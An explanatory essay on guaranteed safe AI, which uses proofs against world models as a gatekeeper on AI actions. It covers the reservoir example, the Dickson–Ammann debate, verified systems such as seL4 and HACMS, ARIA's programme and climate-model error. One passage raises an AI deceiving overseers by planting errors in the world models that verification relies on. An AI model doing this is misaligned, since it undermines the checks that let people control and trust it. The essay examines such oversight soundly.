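# Can safety guarantees rest on verification against approximate world models?

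## What does it mean to verify an AI system against a world model?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems with mathematical proof. Before the AI acts, separate software tries to prove that the action will keep the risk of harm below an agreed limit. The AI can act only if the software finds a proof. The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a program or circuit behaves correctly instead of only testing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell co-wrote, gave the family its name and a common structure.

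Proposals to verify AI systems against a world model respond to the limits of testing. Developers mostly check AI models by trying them out and by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Tests can reveal faults, but they don't show how a model would behave on inputs nobody tried. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only on roads like the ones it drove on. That estimate may no longer hold if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars.

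A proof covers every case within a mathematical description of the world, including those nobody thought to try, but somebody has to supply that description.

### The three components

Every proposal in the family has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions would change its surroundings. A *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does.

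Suppose an AI controls the water release from a reservoir with 40 units of free room, and it plans to release 5 units a day. In the world model, the inflow from the river never exceeds 8 units a day. The specification is that the reservoir does not overflow within 10 days. The verifier calculates that the level rises by at most 3 units a day (8 in minus 5 out), or 30 units over the ten days. This is less than 40, so the proof succeeds and the AI may go ahead.

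The proof holds for every pattern of inflow that never exceeds the ceiling, such as ten wet days in a row or a dry week followed by a storm. It also doesn't depend on how the AI arrived at its plan, so the AI can be a huge neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check its output.

Suppose the inflow can in fact reach 10. The level can then rise by 5 a day, so after eight such days the reservoir is full, and on day 9 it overflows. The proof still contains no mistake, because the verifier proved only a conditional statement: *if* inflow never exceeds 8, the reservoir does not overflow within 10 days. That statement remains true even though its premise was false.

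Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition has the same gap. They write π for the AI's policy, the rule by which it picks actions from what it has observed so far, and *m* for the world model. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability of avoiding an overflow. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. The formula uses *m* in place of the real world. They separately require the model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. But a verifier that works inside *m* cannot check whether *m* meets that requirement.

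This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to build tools for this kind of verification. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Ammann, expects AI agents to take over much of the search for proofs. People then have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, so they have to audit these carefully.

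*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, distinguishes several kinds of guarantee, all of which are statements about the world model. A verifier can prove a statement outright. It can prove an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that some component will exceed 15°C while it operates. Or it can produce an estimate, along with a proof that the estimate would approach a correct limit if the computation ran for long enough. This last kind is weaker because nobody can be sure how far off the estimate is when the computation stops.

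### Why outcomes need a world model

Some safety claims need no model of the surroundings. "The AI never orders a release of more than 20 units" is a claim about inputs and outputs. Whatever readings the controller receives, it must output 20 or less, and a verifier can settle this by analysing the program alone.

"The reservoir does not overflow" is a claim about an outcome, and it can't be verified from the program alone. The same command, release 5 units, is safe in a dry month and dangerous in a flood. The verifier therefore also needs some model of how water enters the reservoir.

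Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a screen for machines that synthesise DNA. Checking that a machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list involves only its inputs and outputs. But a rule that it must refuse every sequence that could help make a pathogen concerns outcomes, so the verifier needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is harder still, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it and the world they live in.

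The world model must include everything that bears on the specification, but it can leave out the rest. For example, a reservoir model can omit the fish if the specification only concerns overflow. Deciding what is relevant takes a judgement about the world, which has to be made before anything can be proved.

### Vague is allowed, false is not

The reservoir model failed because it left out something the river can do. It also did not specify the inflow for any particular day, but that imprecision did not cause the failure, because the proof did not depend on knowing it.

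The verifier needs a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, so that anything proved about the model also holds for the system. Dalrymple and colleagues use a formal version that compares the two step by step. Whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must allow a corresponding move between the corresponding model states. The model may also contain moves that never happen in reality.

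Ammann gives the example of a model in which the temperature stays below 50. The model does not specify whether the temperature is 12 or 49, but it is accurate as long as the real temperature stays below 50. Safety guarantees need this kind of accuracy before they need exactness. For the same reason, they do not need perfect knowledge of the starting point. If the operators know only that the reservoir has between 35 and 45 units of free room, the verifier can assume 35, and the proof still holds because the level rises by at most 30.

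The usual way to build such vagueness into a model is *nondeterminism*, which means leaving open which of several behaviours will occur, without giving them probabilities, so that a proof must cover all of them. In everyday speech "nondeterministic" often means random, but the two are different here. A random model of the river would attach odds to each inflow, perhaps a 5% chance of more than 7 units. The verifier could use those odds to calculate the chance of an overflow, but they would have to be right. The nondeterministic model allows any inflow from 0 to 8 units and gives no odds, so the proof doesn't depend on estimating them correctly.

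Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that can represent both uncertainty with known odds and Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. They define a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. One could also assign probabilities to several complete world models. The paper recommends nondeterminism especially for modelling people. Nobody has a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate, but a model can include a class of actions that a driver or pedestrian might take, and the verifier must then check each one.

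The vaguer a world model is, the fewer plans a verifier can prove safe. Suppose a cautious engineer raises the inflow ceiling from 8 to 12. The new ceiling is much more likely to be true, but the level in the model can now rise by 7 a day, or 70 in ten days, and the verifier must reject a release plan that might have been safe. With a high enough ceiling, it will reject every plan. So the modeller wants the lowest ceiling that is still true, but a lower ceiling is more likely to be false.

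A model can also be good enough for its job without being sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to simulate, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But no one has certified how far it can differ from real rubber, so a proof about the simulated robot would not carry over to the real one. For such cases, Ammann suggests a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and hands over to a simpler controller if they diverge.

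### A scale of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources of a world model from Level 0 to Level 5, by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it. The right-hand column applies this scale to the reservoir.

| Level | World model | What it could mean for the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design of the AI | An AI that learned from old records of gate settings |
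| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts tomorrow's water level |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | A system that proposes many accounts of how rain turns into inflow, and gives reasonable weight to the hydrologists' own |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for rain, soil and river that hydrologists have gone through line by line |
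| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A water balance with a proof that it follows from the physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | A limit on the gate commands themselves |

Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 uses a world model. At Level 0 nobody has written the assumptions down, while a Level 5 claim makes no assumptions about the world because it has to hold whatever the world is like. "No overflow" could never pass at Level 5, since some possible world has enough rain to fill any reservoir. In practice, only claims about the system's own outputs, like the limit of 20 units, can pass.

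Level 1 is attractive because a network trained on enough data can predict very well, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy. Errors can enter through the observations, the model's memory, its dynamics or the way a planner uses it, and lead to an unsafe decision. In the reservoir example, the specification concerns only the day of the flood, and a network could predict the water level correctly on 99 days out of 100 but be wrong on that day.

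Much of the research effort is in the middle of the scale. In one approach, language models write the world model as a probabilistic program. People can then read the program, which is ordinary code that includes random choices. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could reach Level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a related aim, which is to create agents that learn a predictive model from experience and also build a symbolic version of it that a verifier can use. It cites existing methods for measuring the error such an abstraction introduces, but the combined system is still a research goal.

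Level 4 relies on physics, which is incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that its best theories are nevertheless completely accurate within certain domains, and that the gaps, such as quantum gravity, are irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification then has to include a clause that keeps the system inside those domains. The computation would be immense. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that even perfect laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on what human cells contain, which has to be learned from observation.

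Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5, which looks too generous. The reservoir model is written by hand, but somebody chose its ceiling of 8 from river records rather than deriving it from a law of physics. By the paper's own definitions, that makes the model Level 3 at best, and many engineering models contain numbers chosen this way. A single system can also mix levels, with strict models of its own sensors and much looser ones of the people around it, so a level describes one part of a world model better than the whole.

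### Three ways for a forecast to go wrong

The reservoir model could be wrong about more than the inflow ceiling. Weather and climate scientists have had to classify such errors for decades. *Uncertainty*, a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, traces them to a model's initial conditions, parameters and structure.

An error in the *starting state* is a wrong belief about current conditions. If a faulty gauge shows 40 units of free room when there are only 25, even an inflow within the ceiling can cause an overflow on day 9, when the rise reaches 27. Better measurement reduces this kind of error, but it cannot eliminate it in weather forecasting because, as *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) explains, observations of the atmosphere are never complete in practice.

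*Parameters* are the fixed numbers in the equations. A ceiling of 8 that should have been 10 is a parameter error, and once noticed, it can be fixed by changing the number.

*Structural model error* occurs when the form of a model's equations differs from the real dynamics in a way that no choice of parameter values can fix. In the reservoir model, 5 units leave every day. If the real outlet slowly clogs with debris as the water rises, the outflow depends on the water level, and no constant can reproduce that. A modeller could account for the clogging by allowing any outflow within a range, but only if they had thought that the outlet might clog.

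Climate models have this problem on a large scale. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) points out that structural error can make a model fail to match the observations whatever its parameter values. Much of this error comes from *parameterizations*, the simplified formulas that stand in for processes too small or too complex for the model to compute, such as clouds.

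Weather prediction and climate prediction use similar physics to answer different questions. A weather forecast predicts exact conditions on a particular day and depends mostly on the starting state, while a climate projection predicts averages over years or decades and depends mostly on constraints on the system, such as the composition of the atmosphere and the shape of the Earth's orbit. A poor forecast for two weeks ahead is therefore not a good test of a projection for two decades ahead, according to *Why should I trust scientists’ climate projections for 50 or 100 years*, an explainer from the US agency NOAA.

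Dalrymple and colleagues list a "climate agent" among the applications of guaranteed safe AI. This AI would design geoengineering measures and prove, relative to a climate model, that they stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. ARIA's current plan is more modest. Ammann includes climate and weather modelling among the programme's possible applications, but says that the aim there is not certified autonomy, and that in such fields the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency".

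### Is the world too complex to model?

The obvious objection is that no model of anything complicated will be good enough. The critic Andrew Dickson, quoted by Ammann, writes that the proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself" but only about simplified and uncertain representations of it. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three answers.

The first is to put the uncertainty into the model. If nobody knows the inflow, the model should leave it unspecified. If the model has some chance of being wrong at each step, a simple formula can lower the guarantee to reflect that chance. This approach handles only the uncertainties somebody has thought of, so it doesn't protect against a clogged outlet that nobody suspected, unless a margin left for some other reason happens to be wide enough.

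Their second answer is that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world in which it can do so must permit sufficiently accurate models. This is the weakest of the three answers, because an agent can reach its goal even when no model is good enough for verification. The agent needs only one route that works and can correct its course when something unexpected happens, whereas a verifier needs a model, in advance, that covers every way things could go badly.

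The third answer is that the objection applies to every strategy for making AI safe, because each relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. Testers, for example, assume that the AI will meet conditions like those in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if no world model can be accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. They seem to be right, but this is as much a reason to distrust other guarantees as to trust this one. The advantage of a world model is that its assumptions are explicit. A hydrologist with forty years of river records can look at the ceiling of 8 and say that it is too low. An AI that learned from old gate settings also depends on some assumption about inflow, but that assumption isn't written down where the hydrologist could correct it.

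## What have proofs about real machines covered so far?

Engineers have used formal verification on spacecraft, aircraft and servers. Both sides of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI accept that these proofs were correct. They disagree about how much of a machine's behaviour the proofs covered, and about whether later proofs could cover more.

### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique begins with the point that proofs are about symbols. A program consists of symbols, so a verifier can reason about it directly. A landing on Mars is a physical event, so a proof can only be about a written description of it. Physics, chemistry and biology do not supply a complete set of rules for writing that description.

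Dickson's main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on part of the lander. In Dickson's account, this guaranteed that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the descent, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

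The verified part was probably smaller than Dickson suggests. Dickson relies on Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, which describes checks on the design for terrain-relative navigation. This system works out the lander's position from pictures of the ground. The checks covered everything the design could do given any legal input. So even this narrow proof needed an assumption about the surroundings, namely which inputs count as legal.

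Dickson's second case is self-driving cars. Their makers have spent heavily on safety and use formal methods to check the onboard models, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. No DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make smallpox, either. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson takes their absence as a sign that they are not practical.

This is good evidence about what was practical in 2024. How far it applies to the future depends on why the proofs are missing. AI that finds proofs easily would remove the obstacle if it was the labour of finding them, but would change little if it was the lack of a good enough model. Dickson thinks it was mostly the model, and gives biology as an example. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells,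 and a harmful virus might act over years.

### Ammann's reply

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees are about a model. Ammann objects that Dickson considers only certainty and rough estimates, overlooking proofs in between, such as a proof of an upper limit on a probability. Dickson also asks for an exact model where an accurate one would do.

Ammann applies this to the virus. To show that a virus cannot infect anyone, it might be enough to check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the pair could let the virus in. Each check concerns a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres, whereas predicting how often an infected person will cough would require an impossible simulation. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because tests based on a sound over-approximation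 usually reject some safe cases.

The example shows that answering a safety question can be far easier than making a full prediction. But it addresses a narrower question than Dickson's, because someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful DNA sequence directly into a cell, whether or not a virus could get in. The checks also require a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous pair, and Ammann says the scheme as a whole is beyond current capabilities.

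Dickson also objects that any guarantee about the physical world will hold only for a short time. Ammann answers that a short guarantee can still be useful. An operator can let the AI act for a limited period, then shut it down or switch to a safe mode unless a new proof is ready. In some designs, the verifier checks only two steps ahead, to show that a simpler backup controller could still recover. These approaches all require a safe way to stop, such as a warehouse robot standing still. A ship's autopilot can't simply switch off in a storm.

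Ammann replies that the approach suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow quickly, so a verifier that starts with a narrow range of possible states soon has to consider a much wider one. Eventually that range includes nearly everything the system ever does. Ammann's examples of suitable domains are electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development processes. Chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Problems that depend on what particular people do are also a poor fit, unless behaviour averages out reliably across large numbers of people.

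That excludes a good deal. Dickson used chatbots as an example of something nobody will verify, and the two now agree on that. Weather is excluded too. Climate is less clear, because projections depend much less on the starting state, so the answer may differ from one specification to another. The limit also affects the domains that Ammann keeps. Electricity demand and wind farm output both depend on the weather, so a proof about a grid has to include some assumption about the atmosphere.

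Ammann is still left with the substantial claim that many narrow applications could together protect much of the infrastructure that a hostile AI, or a person using one, would attack. This is partly an empirical question, and systems that already have proofs provide some evidence.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that had already passed verification. A distributed system runs on several computers, which exchange messages and must keep their data consistent even when one crashes. Over more than eight months, the team read the code and tested it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk.

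They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although the team searched specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network, disk and operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

Chapar gives the clearest example of a false premise. Its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the prototype sent updates by UDP, which can lose messages or deliver them twice. When an old update arrived a second time, the server wrote it over a newer one. A user could then see the reply to a request but not the request itself. Verdi had a subtler problem, because its proof left out how much memory a function in the verified code would need. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another would crash while running that function to work out what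 to send it.

The verification tools also had bugs. When the proving software crashed, one IronFleet tool misread its output and reported success. It would then pass any program, including one that asserted something false.

In one of the specification bugs, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew their specification did not cover duplicates. Fonseca's team still counted it as a bug because most people building on such a system would expect that protection.

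For comparison, the team reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in everyday use. Of the 555 bugs sampled, 12 were in protocols, and each system had at least one of these. The team warns against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. The verified sample is also small, at three prototypes and 16 bugs. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Most of the 16 bugs came from a mistaken belief about something outside the verified code, much like the belief that the river never exceeds 8 units.

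An earlier test of compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, found the same pattern. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers found 325 bugs in various C compilers by feeding them random programs. A few were in CompCert, which has a proof of correctness, but these were in a part the proof did not cover and in CompCert's model of the hardware. The researchers found no cases of wrong code from the verified middle part in six years of processor time.

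### A kernel and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and one of its jobs is to keep programs from interfering with each other. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its makers needed two person-years to design and write it, and eleven more to prove it correct.

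seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted, including that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (on one type of processor) and another 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies. The developers advise anyone who worries about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead, because the assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble.

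One assumption on the list is false, and the developers know it. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The model leaves out timing, and an attacker can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. Listing a known gap is useful because users can look for other protection against timing attacks, but it doesn't help with gaps that nobody has noticed.

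The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 and other verified software on real vehicles in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). It hired a "red team" of professional attackers, who began with a small quadcopter and an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. At first they could take over the quadcopter in flight, and according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on seL4's part in the project, they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

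Researchers then rebuilt the software. For the quadcopter, they proved among other things that it would ignore any command without valid credentials, and that any proper command it received would eventually reach the motors. The red team had six weeks, the full source code and all the design documents, but failed to break in. In the next round, the attackers started with full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera software. They wrecked the camera software but got no further. DARPA's *HACMS* recounts that the attackers repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and failed again.

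This is much stronger evidence than a proof alone, because the attackers could look for any false premise within the rules. But the rules excluded a lot. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to it. They also excluded radio jamming, which is why the quadcopter proof covers only commands that reach the quadcopter. Most of the software on the vehicles had no proof of correctness, and the argument that secure components made the whole vehicle secure was still informal.

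The HACMS theorems concerned who could send the helicopter commands and which programs could affect which others. They had little to do with wind or a failing engine, and nobody proved that the helicopter would stay in the air. The proofs about its software made a real aircraft much harder to hijack, which answers one version of Dickson's doubt. HACMS leaves open whether anyone can prove that an aircraft flies safely through real weather.

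### Building the surroundings to fit the model

HACMS went well partly because the engineers could change the machine. seL4 already had a proof that it keeps programs apart, so Boeing's engineers rearranged the helicopter's software until that separation was enough for the security they wanted. They moved the old software into a sealed compartment, divided it into several compartments with narrow connections, and rewrote the most critical parts. Chapar's developers had similar options once they knew about the network bug. They could model the unreliable network or stop using UDP.

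The reservoir operators could do something like this too. Instead of hoping that inflow never exceeds 8 units a day, they could build a gate upstream that diverts anything above 8 into another channel. The premise would then depend on a gate they can inspect, rather than on a guess about the river. (They would have to be sure that the gate works and that the other channel can take the water.)

Even if clouds are hard to compute, a modeller cannot remove them from the sky or isolate them from the rest of the weather, so the model has to fit the atmosphere as it is. Chapar's developers could have read that UDP loses messages, because people designed UDP and documented how it behaves. Clouds have no such documentation, so facts about them have to come from observation.

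But engineered systems are not always easy to describe. In a call for research proposals from May 2026, Ammann points out that the behaviour of processors is typically described only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and that ambiguities are discovered when two processors behave differently. Many machines also work in natural conditions that engineers can't redesign the way they can a computer, such as the Martian wind around the Mars lander.

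### ARIA changes course

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI, the most direct attempt so far to build what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, with £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

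In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and that he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, says that £18 million moved from this work to tools for modelling and verification.

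ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although projects from the first round, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continued. The cancelled round was meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to giving everyone access to powerful general-purpose AI. According to Ammann, companies had already made high-risk AI openly available by then. The May thesis adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

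The first focus is now cybersecurity, with £20 million for teams that build verified software and a red team that tries to break it. Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, partly because results come faster in information technology. Ammann also argues that cybersecurity is well suited to proof. An attack over a network consists of bits sent to a machine, so in principle one can specify everything the machine may do in response and prove that it does nothing else.

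The argument covers only what Ammann calls "pure cyber", which excludes attacks that trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system or tamper with equipment before delivery. By the estimate in the call, pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. That is more than the 20% that software contributed to the risk on Mars, but the proof still doesn't cover most of the problem.

The change means that the programme's main demonstrations will come from the kind of setting where verification had already worked. ARIA hopes to extend the programme to physical systems as the tools mature, but it ends in late 2027. For now, it will produce less evidence than planned about proofs that depend on a model of nature. ARIA did not cite the difficulty of world models as a reason for the change, so it has not conceded that Dickson was right.

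### Cheaper proofs, same premises

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions because proofs are easy to check. A small program can check every step of a proof and reject it if any is wrong, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an untrusted AI wrote it. But no such program can check whether a premise is true of the world.

AI can already find many such proofs. Ammann's call for proposals cites *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether off-the-shelf language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the language of IronFleet's proofs, and on 27% of those in Lean, another proof language. But the specifications came with the tasks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a specification requires the right behavior.

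Dickson had similarly predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann is more hopeful about the models, because an AI assistant could suggest corrections to a world model or search for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. But Ammann doesn't want AI to take over the modelling completely, because its errors or attempts to deceive could then end up in the premises. Human experts would still have to read the model and decide whether to believe it. That can be hard even for a small, artificial world. IronFleet's specification covered only messages between servers, yet its developers and Fonseca's team could not agree on whether it had a bug.

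## Where do errors in weather and climate models come from?

Climate modellers have spent decades working out how far to trust models of a system they can't redesign. Their models start from well-established physics and work very well for some questions, but they still contain large errors. Many of the worst arise when modellers turn the laws of physics into calculations a computer can do.

### From physical laws to a grid

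The core of a climate model is a set of equations that describe how fluids move. Nobody can solve these exactly for the whole atmosphere, so modellers divide the air and the ocean into boxes. For each box the computer stores one temperature, one humidity, one wind speed and so on. It then calculates how much air, heat and water flow between neighbouring boxes over a short time step, updates the stored values, and repeats this until it has simulated a day or a century. Weather models work the same way, and the first climate models were developed from them.

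*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the typical width of a box in a global model as 25 to 300 km. A thundercloud may be only a few kilometres across, so the flow between boxes can't represent it. But modellers can't leave clouds out, because clouds reflect sunlight, trap heat and carry moist air upwards. So they add parameterizations, which estimate the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from the values stored for that box. Other parameterizations cover turbulence, water in the soil and the reflectivity of snow.

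The simplest cloud parameterization is an empirical formula that takes the humidity and temperature of a box and returns the fraction that is cloudy. More elaborate versions treat all the rising air in the box as one or more warm plumes that mix with the surrounding air as they climb. The modeller has to choose the mixing rate, which neither theory nor observation determines precisely.

### Why the average is not enough

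Suppose the air in a box contains, on average, 80% of the water it can hold as vapour. Cloud forms wherever the water content exceeds 100%. If the content is 80% everywhere, there is no cloud. If it varies evenly across the box from 50% to 110%, one sixth of the box is cloudy, and if it varies from 40% to 120%, a quarter is.

All three boxes have the same average and follow the same law of condensation. If *m* is the average content and the air varies evenly from *m* − *w* to *m* + *w*, the cloudy fraction is (*m* + *w* − 100) / (2*w*), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The model calculates *m* from the flow between boxes. It has no equation for *w*, which depends on things like hills, patches of warm ground and the remains of earlier storms. The modeller has to supply *w* as a fixed number or through another formula.

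Small-scale detail doesn't always cause this problem. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a bottle of gas from its temperature and density, without tracking its molecules, because the molecules collide so often that they settle into the same statistical pattern almost at once. Clouds don't settle this way. They range from a few metres to hundreds of kilometres across, and their arrangement depends on what happened hours earlier. Two boxes with identical stored values can therefore contain different clouds, but a fixed formula will give the same answer for both. This is a structural model error, because no choice of *w* can be right for both boxes.

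Small errors in modelled clouds matter because the Earth's temperature depends on a close balance between the energy it absorbs and the energy it loses. Hourdin and colleagues put the net cooling effect of clouds at about 20 watts per square metre, with an uncertainty of several watts. An error of one watt per square metre in the global balance typically changes a model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. A 5% error in the effect of clouds is about that size, so it can change a model's temperature by as much as the world has warmed since 1880, which is about 1.2°C.

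### Tuning

Modellers deal with this by *tuning*, which means choosing parameter values that bring the model's output close to selected observations. When Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres in 2014, 22 said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as the energy balance right. They most commonly adjusted cloud parameters.

One such parameter controls how fast ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Modellers can adjust the speed until both flows are near the observed 240 watts per square metre. No instrument can measure a single average fall speed for a box 100 km wide, so modellers can't look up the correct value.

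Without tuning, a model would be useless for most purposes, because its energy balance has to be right to within a few tenths of a watt per square metre. Many models save computing time by not recalculating radiation at every step, and this shortcut alone can cause an error of several watts per square metre. The main risk of tuning is that a model can match the observations because two errors cancel.

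The warming of the last century shows how this can happen. Greenhouse gases heat the planet, while aerosols (fine particles, many from pollution) mostly cool it by an uncertain amount. Warming is roughly the net heating divided by a damping factor, which is the extra heat Earth sends to space and into the deep ocean for each degree it warms. The table gives invented numbers for two models, with heating and cooling in watts per square metre and damping in watts per square metre per degree.

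| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Damping | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Greenhouse heating so far | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Aerosol cooling so far | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| **Warming so far** | **1.0°C** | **1.0°C** |
| Greenhouse heating later | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Aerosol cooling later, with clean air | 0 | 0 |
| **Warming later** | **2.8°C** | **4.0°C** |

Both models reproduce the past perfectly, but at least one of them is wrong about the future. If Model A is correct, Model B has too little damping and too much aerosol cooling, and these errors cancel only until the air gets cleaner.

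Something similar may have happened in real models. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with a stronger response to heating tended to have less net heating, which made their simulations of the past more alike than they should have been. This pattern was less clear in later models. Hourdin and colleagues also describe a model from the US laboratory GFDL that warmed too little over the twentieth century because pollution affected its clouds too strongly. Tests on the finished model showed that its developers could have made the warming more realistic by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but one smaller than observations support.

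Modellers disagree about whether to tune to twentieth-century warming. In the poll, 35% rated it as very important or decisive, while 30% would not consider it during development. Even the second group can't fully avoid tuning to it, because they know how much the world has warmed and may stop adjusting a model once its warming looks right.

Cancelling errors also make models harder to improve. If a modeller replaces a bad cloud formula with a better one, errors elsewhere in the model are no longer cancelled, and the model may match observations less well than before. But tuning can reveal a structural error. If the best value of a parameter is physically implausible, or differs from one region to another, the formula is probably wrong. Some errors persist whatever parameter values the modellers choose, such as the second band of tropical rain that many models produce in the Pacific, south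 of the equator.

### The models that warmed too much

Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) so that others can compare the results. One of these experiments measures *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In CMIP5, the project's fifth round, sensitivities ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C. In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020) found a range of 1.8 to 5.6°C among the first 27 models of the sixth round. Ten were above 4.5°C. The average rose from 3.3 to 3.9°C between rounds, but with so few models the increase was not statistically significant.

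Zelinka and colleagues traced most of the increase to low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if warming reduces them, the ocean absorbs more sunlight and warms further. This is called a positive cloud feedback. In the older models, low clouds in this region gained water as the sea warmed, which made them more reflective and limited the warming. The newer models showed little of this effect. The average strength of the other feedbacks barely changed.

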